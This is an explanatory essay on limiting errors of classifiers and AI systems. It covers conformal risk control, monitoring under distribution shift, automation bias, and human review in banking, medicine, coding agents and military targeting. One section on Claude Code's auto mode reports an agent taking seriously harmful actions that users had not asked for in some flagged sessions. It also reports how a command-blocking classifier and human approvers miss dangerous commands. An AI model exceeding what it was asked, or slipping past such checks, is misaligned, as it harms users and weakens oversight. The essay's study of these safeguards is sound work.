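Suppose a school wants a gun detector to miss no more than 5% of guns. The school has 99 calibration cases, each a video of a different gun in a different place.

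1. The school runs the detector on all 99 videos and sorts the scores. The lowest five are 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.41.
2. For each possible threshold, it counts the missed guns, adds one, and divides by 100, which is the number of videos plus one.
3. It picks the highest threshold for which the result is no more than 5%. This allows four misses, so the threshold is 0.41.

If the next gun resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector will miss it only if it falls in one of the lowest five, which has a 5% chance. The general rule also covers errors of different sizes. If R is the average loss on n calibration cases, B the largest possible loss and α the limit, the threshold must satisfy

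[n / (n + 1)] × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

When a miss counts as a loss of 1, the second term is 1/(n + 1), so with 99 videos the school can't promise a miss rate below 1%. To promise a rate of one in a million, it would need 999,999 videos and no misses.

That is a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over all the sets of videos the school might have collected, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For the 99 videos the school has, there is about a 44% chance that a threshold chosen this way will miss more than 5% of guns in the long run. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they applied the method to images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software missed. The average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.9%, but the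 results typically varied by about one percentage point either way.

A related method gives a guarantee for the threshold actually chosen. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) start by assuming that every threshold is unsafe, then look for evidence against that assumption. The school would list some thresholds in advance, starting with the most cautious. At each one, it would calculate the probability of seeing as few misses as it did if the true miss rate were 5%. It would stop when that probability exceeded 5%.

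| Threshold | Guns missed out of 99 | Chance of so few misses if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.6% | Accept |
| 0.15 | 1 | 3.9% | Accept |
| 0.20 | 2 | 12.2% | Stop |

The school would use 0.15 instead of 0.41 and accept more false alarms. In return, there is at most a 5% chance that the procedure has picked a threshold that misses more than 5% of guns. The fixed order matters because, if the school tested 20 thresholds in no particular order, a standard correction would require a probability below 0.25% for each, and even a threshold with no misses would fail.

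*Learn then Test* can also limit errors that may rise or fall as the threshold increases, which basic conformal risk control can't do. For example, raising the threshold can never increase recall, but it can raise or lower precision. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for computer-written medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements and *Learn then Test* to limit omissions, which depend on two settings.

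### When future cases are different

Both guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Learn then Test* assumes independent draws from the same population. If the school filmed its 99 guns in bright corridors, neither guarantee applies in a dark parking lot.

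One remedy is to give some calibration cases more weight. If 10% of the videos are dark but half of future cases will be, each dark video should count five times and each bright one about 0.56 times. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this idea to calibration data that keep arriving, so that the guarantee holds however often someone checks it. But it assumes the correct weights are known, and in practice someone has to estimate them and may get them wrong. Large weights also make the result depend heavily on a few cases. With 99 videos, the school would be relying heavily on about 10 dark ones, and weighting couldn't help if it had none.

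A system can also change the cases it will face later, by learning or by acting differently. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that an earlier method for this situation limits risk only on average, so a single deployment can still be unsafe. The paper offers a guarantee that a given deployment is probably safe, but the guarantee is exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

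Other researchers try to detect the effects of the change instead of predicting it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) makes no assumption about how the cases will change. As results arrive, its method calculates a lower bound on the system's average loss so far and raises an alarm if even that bound is too high. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) takes a similar approach. True answers are often expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few of them with a model's predictions.

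The monitor can also rest on faulty assumptions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines systems that keep adapting while they monitor themselves. Their successive scores depend on one another, which breaks the assumption behind the alarm. Even a sound monitor usually needs several errors before it can raise an alarm, which is acceptable for misfiled emails but not for strikes.

### How a clean test can mislead

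Wrong labels in the test data can make a classifier's error rate look higher or lower than it is. If people mislabel one case in 1,000, a perfect classifier will appear to make 3,000 errors in 3 million trials. People can recheck the cases where the label and the classifier disagree, but this won't catch cases where the labeler and the classifier made the same mistake.

Differing definitions of a reportable crash cause similar trouble. Driverless car companies have had to report minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing the raw totals would have made the automated cars look several times worse than they were.

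Sometimes acting on a classification prevents anyone from learning whether it was correct. If a bank refuses a payment, it usually can't find out whether the payment was legitimate. After a strike, an army may never learn whether the person it killed was a fighter. If it counts such people as fighters by default, its records will show high precision even if many of them weren't. False negatives can also go unnoticed, since few organizations investigate the cases their software lets through.

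A bank can estimate how often it blocks honest payments by approving a few suspicious ones at random. Suppose it would normally block 10,000 payments a month but lets 100 of them through, and 60 prove honest. It can then estimate that about 60% of its blocks are mistakes, give or take 10 percentage points. A tax agency could likewise investigate some applications at random, including ones with low scores. This kind of experiment is far harder to justify when acting on a flag means killing someone and ignoring it may allow an attack.

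A test can also miss situations that are rare in the sample but common on a particular day. Suppose a gun detector always fails when a student in military costume carries a musical instrument, and this happens once in 100,000 cases. A random test of 30,000 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such student. On a dress-up day, though, it might happen once in 100 cases, making this error 1,000 times as common as usual. Testers therefore need to seek out difficult situations. They also need to report those results separately, because a sample chosen for its difficulty can't give the overall error rate.

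### Using a system without proof

If the current method is dangerous, waiting for proof leaves people exposed to it for longer. Kalra and Paddock point out that keeping good driverless cars off the road would prolong the harm that human drivers cause. They recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

A pilot can begin with the system making decisions that nobody acts on. A bank could score payments for a month without acting on the scores, then check which payments customers reported as fraud. Refusing a payment would hide whether it was fraudulent. The bank could then let the system act on more payments in stages. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so the next n cases should produce no more than about three errors on average. That many errors is acceptable for gathering more evidence if each one delays a payment,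 but not if each one leads to a wrongful arrest.

Monitoring after release works only if the organization finds out about mistakes. If an update raises a system's error rate to one in 1,000 and the system handles 10,000 cases a day, it will make about 10 mistakes a day. But if only one victim in 20 complains, staff will hear of one mistake every two days. If complaints take years to reach anyone, as they did in Michigan, the organization needs to audit a random sample of decisions rather than rely on complaints.

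Evidence from other sources can make a short test more convincing. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage, since nobody would release one without earlier grounds for confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw causing one error in 10,000 cases, and that otherwise it almost never errs. After 30,000 cases without an error, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall only to about 5%. The conclusion they can draw from the same test therefore depends on how good the earlier evidence was. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove.

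As evidence about deaths, Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can cover events too rare to appear in the mileage, but because they recreate human drivers' crashes, they can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

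An organization can also restrict what the system may do until there is better evidence of its accuracy. If 300 flags in a row are correct, the share of wrong flags is probably below 1%. That is enough evidence to hold a payment that the customer can release with a phone call. If an arrest requires 99.9% certainty, the organization would need about 3,000 correct flags in a row. The system could hold payments while the organization collects the other 2,700.

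## Does human review make up for a classifier's mistakes?

An organization that can't show that its classifier makes few mistakes often has a person approve each action instead. This approval is usually considered more important when the stakes are higher. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a promise made in March by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In July, members of Congress from both parties backed a bill that would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Civilian law relies on the same safeguard, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds in European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and an Indian court ruling on Aadhaar, the national identity system.

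How much safety a reviewer adds depends on the catch rate, the share of the classifier's mistakes that the reviewer stops. Suppose a classifier raises 1,000 flags, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the reviewer never rejects a correct one.

| Catch rate | Wrong flags acted on | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 94.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 98.9% |
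| 99% | 1 | 99.9% |

A reviewer who catches half the mistakes halves the harm, which may be well worth the salary. But if the action requires 99.9% certainty, the reviewer has to catch slightly more than 99% of the mistakes. Organizations seldom test their reviewers, so they seldom know whether their reviewers can do that.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

One large test comes from Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's AI models write software and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission for many of these commands. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced that default with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each command and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

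Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing human review with a classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

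The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the decline may be due to differences in which testers reached 50 requests, rather than fatigue.

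Even a weak reviewer could help by catching what the software misses. The published figures let us calculate how often that happened.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than one time in 100, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognize too.

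There are good reasons not to generalize too far from this experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make Claude Code more attractive to customers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's data is at risk. The experiment also measured only recall, so a full comparison would need to include how often people and software each block harmless commands.

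Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The company still advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that a business and its customers depend on), even though people in one study missed six out of seven dangerous commands. An engineer who makes one such change a week and knows what it should look like is in a much better position to spot a mistake than a tester answering a fiftieth request. Users also appear to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes but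 only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. The study also didn't test the kind of review that Anthropic recommends.

Asking too often can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

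### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the software didn't point it out. A reviewer who examines only the items a classifier flags can't correct its false negatives.

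*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

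The problem may come more from seeing someone else's answer first than from that answer coming from a machine. In an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. A second human reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict could be misled in the same way.

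Experts do better when they have already formed a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. Pathologists switched sides to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. The AI misled them in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger, but the study had too little data for a firm conclusion.

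Cadets at the US Military Academy were also fairly resistant to incorrect advice from a decision support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that they followed it 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. The experiment tested only errors of commission, and the cadets weren't making decisions in a war.

Much of the research may exaggerate automation bias in professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Anthropic's testers fall in between, since they were professionals working on someone else's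 project.

Reviewers can also rely on a system too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of Kentucky judges who had a tool that estimated defendants' risk. The judges at first adjusted their decisions to the tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their old habits. A reviewer who overrides a tool at random is as likely to reject good advice as bad, so whether the judges' decisions got better or worse depends on whether they or the tool were right when they disagreed.

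People and software can do better together than people alone if the organization divides the work well. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read each of the riskiest scans, and one read each of the others. In results published in 2025, this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual system, in which two radiologists read every scan. The rate of false alarms barely changed, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Radiologists still made the final decisions, but they spent more of their time on the riskiest scans.

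### Santoro's case against last-minute approval

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro rejects the common rule of having a person approve a system's decisions. He accepts that human oversight can work in traffic management or the delivery of public services, where mistakes are visible and officials have time to reconsider. In combat, a person may have seconds to decide, little information and no way to undo a strike, so last-minute approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest.

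In the essay's main example, a report links a threat to a white van, and an operator then sees a white van that could be carrying explosives or groceries. The operator has to judge which from its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro disputes the common view that only a human can weigh such clues, arguing that if they are systematic enough to guide a person, developers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the person is relying on an intuition shaped by stress and fatigue. In answer to the objection that every battle is different, Santoro adds that a situation too new for a well-trained model will probably also confuse an exhausted soldier.

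Santoro concludes that military leaders should decide how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians when they design the system. Operators should then watch its overall performance and step in if it behaves strangely, rather than approve each target. US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require someone to approve every attack.

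This revives Sparrow's worry that nobody could be held responsible for a wrongful strike. Santoro would hold everyone in the chain accountable to different degrees, as military law already does when it distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence. An engineer who ignored a known flaw would bear more blame than one who followed proper procedures. This seems fairer than blaming only an operator who had no real chance to notice the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly requires that responsibility be traceable to a person who understood what the system was doing and could influence it.

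An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) also gives reasons to doubt the value of final human approval. Before an attack, a commander may already have set the area, the kinds of target, the confidence threshold and the conditions for calling it off. The person asked to approve the attack may have been awake for 18 hours and have no time to check anything. The essay still describes final approval as sometimes essential.

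### Does the argument succeed?

Santoro's argument is most convincing against approval by someone with, in the essay's words, "no more information than the system itself possesses", but many reviewers have more. A recent satellite image of the school in Minab would have shown a reviewer something that the target database didn't contain. A developer could add such images to the system, but a person can notice that information is missing without having predicted the gap.

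People can also hold fire when a situation looks strange. A classifier may give a novel case a very high score, and a separate test for unfamiliar cases will also make errors. Where waiting is reasonably safe, a case that neither the person nor the model can reliably classify is a reason not to strike.

Even a doubling of the error rate can be hard to detect by monitoring overall performance. Suppose a system normally chooses the wrong target in 2% of strikes, and an update raises this to 4%. A monitor would expect two mistakes per 100 strikes before the update and four after it. If the monitor raised the alarm at four or more mistakes, it would miss the change 43% of the time. Without the update, it would raise a false alarm in about one of every seven batches of 100 strikes. These figures assume that the monitor learns of every mistake immediately, which armies rarely do.

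In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) disputes that designers can settle the balance in advance. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on circumstances such as who is in the building at the time and what the attack would achieve. Dorsey argues that turning this judgment into numbers pushes aside the legal and ethical reasoning it requires, and that systems built for speed make this worse.

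Dorsey's example of such a number is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit on how many civilian deaths a commander may accept without asking a more senior officer for permission. It resembles what Santoro proposes because leaders set it before anyone knows the details of a strike. The limit can be useful if it makes officers stop and ask. But a commander with a limit of ten may come to regard nine deaths as acceptable without considering whether the target justifies any.

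But Dorsey doesn't think a person in the loop solves the problem either. Dorsey warns that relying on decision support software can weaken the judgment that human oversight depends on, yet people often treat the software's errors as unimportant because they assume this oversight will correct them. Santoro and Dorsey therefore agree that a rushed approval is a poor safeguard. Santoro would make important decisions earlier, while Dorsey wants commanders to keep making them case by case, which requires giving them time.

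Witnesses raised the same concern on September 16, 2026, at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, according to the commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

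This testimony supports Santoro's doubts about human approval, but it doesn't follow that armies should stop requiring it. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion, calling for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. If people can't check targets as fast as software produces them, an army can remove the check or slow the software down. Santoro largely takes the speed of combat as given, which is reasonable when a missile is approaching but not when planners are choosing which buildings to bomb next week.

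Others think Santoro's picture of a lone operator is misleading. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes a longer process in which analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review the target and a commander makes the final decision. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute, as Santoro's article was, insists that commanders must remain the final arbiters of lethal force. Several stages of review are better than one if the reviewers at each stage look at different evidence. If three reviewers each independently catch half the mistakes, one mistake in eight gets through. But reviewers who all consult the same outdated record may all approve the same school as a target.

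### When review adds safety

Reviewers need enough time to reach a different answer from the system's. Abraham's sources said officers spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which would barely be enough to read a file, let alone question it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets stayed the same, each would get a hundredth of the staff time. Scrutiny needn't fall as far, because software can do much of the searching and sorting, but an army that uses the savings to strike more targets will have less time to check each one.

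Giving a reviewer more time won't help much without new information, such as a newer photograph, a phone call or a different database. The reviewer should also form a judgment before seeing the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance on the system, whereas an AI's explanations can increase it unless checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Similarly, for some uses of face recognition, the EU's AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

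Reviewers stay more alert when they have fewer cases to check. Sending them only the cases in the review band keeps the number small, but they then don't see the classifier's confident mistakes. Reviewers also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A more accurate classifier can therefore make reviewers worse at spotting its mistakes, because almost everything they see is correct.

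Reviewers must also be free to refuse, and refusing shouldn't be harder than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. An analyst who has to write a page to reject a target but can approve one with a click faces the same temptation to let a mistake stand, and may also worry about annoying a superior. A refusal must also take effect. At Kenwood High School, armed police came even though three reviewers had canceled the alert about Taki Allen.

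Finally, the organization should measure the catch rate instead of assuming it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of military AI reveal little about how people use it under stress, in a hierarchy and with little time. The tests should therefore cover the people and the software together. Airports already do something like this by inserting images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. This shows how many the screeners catch and makes weapons appear more often, which gives screeners more reason to keep looking.

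The number of planted mistakes affects how precisely the test measures a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer stops 90 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. The organization should also include correct cases to see how many the reviewer wrongly rejects. The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the system really makes. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the classifier had missed, and the second figure is the relevant one if people are there to catch the software's mistakes. An army can't safely add false targets to a live strike list, so it would have to test its analysts in exercises, with the workload and deadlines of a real campaign.

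## How should controls grow with the harm of a wrong action?

An army can test its analysts in exercises, and a bank can have staff label thousands of payments, but no organization can put this much effort into every decision its software makes. The control burden is the testing, evidence, review, delay and record-keeping required before a system may act. Safety engineers and lawmakers have long made this burden heavier for actions that could do more harm, although they measure harm in different ways.

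### What makes a wrong action harmful?

The more severe a mistake would be, the more evidence a system needs. By the rule of three, demonstrating an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases without a mistake.

The number of people affected matters because software repeats its mistakes. If a faulty update wrongly blocks 2% of a bank's 5 million accounts, it locks out 100,000 customers. Trying the update on 1% of accounts first would limit that to about 1,000. A system that acts on many people therefore needs staged releases and a cap on how many actions it can take before someone checks the results.

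Checking can wait until after an action if the action can be reversed. Email filing can be checked later because a misfiled email can be moved back, but a military strike must be checked beforehand. Many actions are only partly reversible. A bank that wrongly closes an account can reopen it, but can't undo the customer's eviction if the closure made them miss the rent.

Mistakes accumulate until someone notices them. Software that wrongly closes 10 accounts a day harms 20 people if the bank notices after two days and 7,300 if it takes two years. Random audits can help the bank notice sooner.

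People can contest a decision only if they know about it, understand the reason and can reach someone with the power to change it. Many of the people MiDAS accused never saw its questions. Giving notice, explaining decisions clearly and hearing appeals quickly add to the control burden, but they also reduce the harm of each mistake. A person targeted by a drone can't appeal, so someone else has to look for evidence in their favor before the strike.

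### Targets for aircraft and factories

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe grade each possible failure of an aircraft system by its worst effect. The table combines their approximate targets with the requirements of DO-178C, the industry's software standard. The last two columns show how many objectives developers must meet, such as tracing code back to written requirements, and how many of those need independent verification.

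| Worst effect of a failure | Highest chance per flight hour | Software objectives | Independently verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| Major: much more work, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| Hazardous: a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| Catastrophic: many deaths | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |

Aviation regulators derived the target for catastrophic failures from past accident rates. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and gave each an equal share, or one failure per billion hours.

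Since nobody can confirm a rate that low by testing, regulators also control how engineers design the aircraft and write its software. They require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, only slightly more than the 62 for software whose failure could be major, but someone independent must verify 30 of them instead of 5.

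IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is common in factories and chemical plants. It has four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a device that acts only in occasional emergencies, such as a valve that relieves pressure in a tank, may fail in 1% to 10% of those emergencies. Each further level divides that range by 10, so at level 4 the device may fail in 0.001% to 0.01%. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without the valve, and its owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail in no more than one emergency in 500, or 0.2%, which puts it at level 2. The standard also requires more independent safety assessment at higher levels, from a separate person at level 1 to a separate organization at level 4.

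These levels limit missed emergencies but not false alarms. That suits a factory, where an unnecessary shutdown costs money but seldom hurts anyone. When a classifier decides whether to summon armed police, either kind of error can get someone hurt, so it needs a limit on both.

### Grading software by how much it controls

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by the severity of the worst outcome and the amount of control the software has. It doesn't use the probability of software failure, which is very hard to estimate. Level 1 in the table is the strictest.

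| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but leaves time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts only with independent safeguards or another party's action | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives an operator information for a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At level 1, developers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis at level 2, and also the design analysis at level 3. Level 4 requires only safety tests.

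Software that informs an operator gets level 3 even if a mistake could kill someone. A program that recommends targets could easily be assigned level 3 too, because a person approves each strike. But Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that automation bias can reduce that person to a passive approver. If reviewers stop only a small share of the mistakes, the software is effectively in control and should be at level 1.

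### Decisions about citizens

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades federal systems by how serious and lasting the effects of a decision are, from level I (minor, brief and reversible) to level IV (very serious and irreversible). Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A general description of how the system works is enough explanation at level I, but at the upper levels the agency must tell people why it refused them something.

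Michigan's fraud findings would probably have been at level III or higher, so MiDAS couldn't have made them alone. That would have helped, though many of the findings that involved staff were wrong too.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. Its rules for high-risk systems were mostly due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them.

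| Class | Examples | Main requirements | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; most live face recognition by police in public places | No use allowed | February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Deciding who gets welfare benefits; credit scoring | Risk management, accuracy testing, logs, human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | Software in some medical devices | The same, alongside existing product rules | August 2, 2028 |
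| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific controls | – |

A list of uses is easy to apply but can treat similar harms differently. For example, the EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts software for detecting financial fraud from that category. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account for suspected fraud may do more harm than one that wrongly refuses a loan. The Act also excludes military systems, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making excludes national security systems.

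### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops use it. At the first review, the officials verify that the planned tests are strict enough given the consequences of an unintended attack. By the second review, the weapon must have test results, trained operators, a legal review and a plan for monitoring it in service. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

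Exempt weapons include those that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The exemptions roughly follow the expected harm, since hitting the wrong object is usually less serious than hitting the wrong person, although the object may have people inside. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were defending against missiles, so similar weapons could qualify for the exemption.

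The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

The directive does not specify an acceptable error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and notes that without the mission condition, an army could eliminate the risk by never attacking. It also calls for minimum standards of reliability but leaves Pentagon officials to set them.

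Its central requirement, that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force, is just as open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original directive nor its revision explained what level is appropriate or who decides. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the United States has defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also explains that there is no fixed level. Flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers both missile defense and drones hunting for tanks, but outsiders can't tell whether the military has met the appropriate level unless someone has to state the level chosen for each weapon.

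The phrase has confused people inside the Pentagon as well. Michael Horowitz, whose office there rewrote the directive, recalled in War on the Rocks in 2025 that many colleagues had wrongly thought it banned autonomous weapons.

The directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to targeting software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. The strike on the school in Minab supports that argument, because the missiles were under human control and the failures came earlier, in choosing the target.

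These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for removing barriers to rapid deployment. In a letter to the secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing and leave commanders less able to exercise judgment.

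Congress could limit how far a revision goes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defense bill that would write the human judgment requirement into law, so a secretary could not remove it by changing a directive. In late October, Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards.

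### Adjusting the checks to each target

The Pentagon's reviews take place before a weapon enters service. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose also varying the amount of human checking from one target to the next. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could verify at every step.

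Their controller has two inputs. One is the AI's confidence that it has found a target, and the other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. The controller then chooses one of three levels of human involvement:

- At the maximum level, people verify the result of every step, including detecting the target, choosing a weapon and assessing the danger to civilians and friendly troops.
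- At the moderate level, people step in only if the AI's confidence or its risk assessment falls short of a strict threshold.
- At the minimum level, the AI carries out all the steps except the last.

At every level, an officer makes the final decision to fire.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 is half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate. Four rules therefore apply equally, one for each combination. The controller averages their results on a scale from 0 (minimum involvement) to 1 (maximum). It chooses the minimum level if the average is below 0.25 and the maximum level if it is above 0.75.

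Suppose the rules give these values:

| AI confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The four values in the example are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5, so the target gets moderate involvement. If the commander turns the dial from 33 to 66, the average falls to 0.125 and the same target gets the minimum, although the evidence about it hasn't changed.

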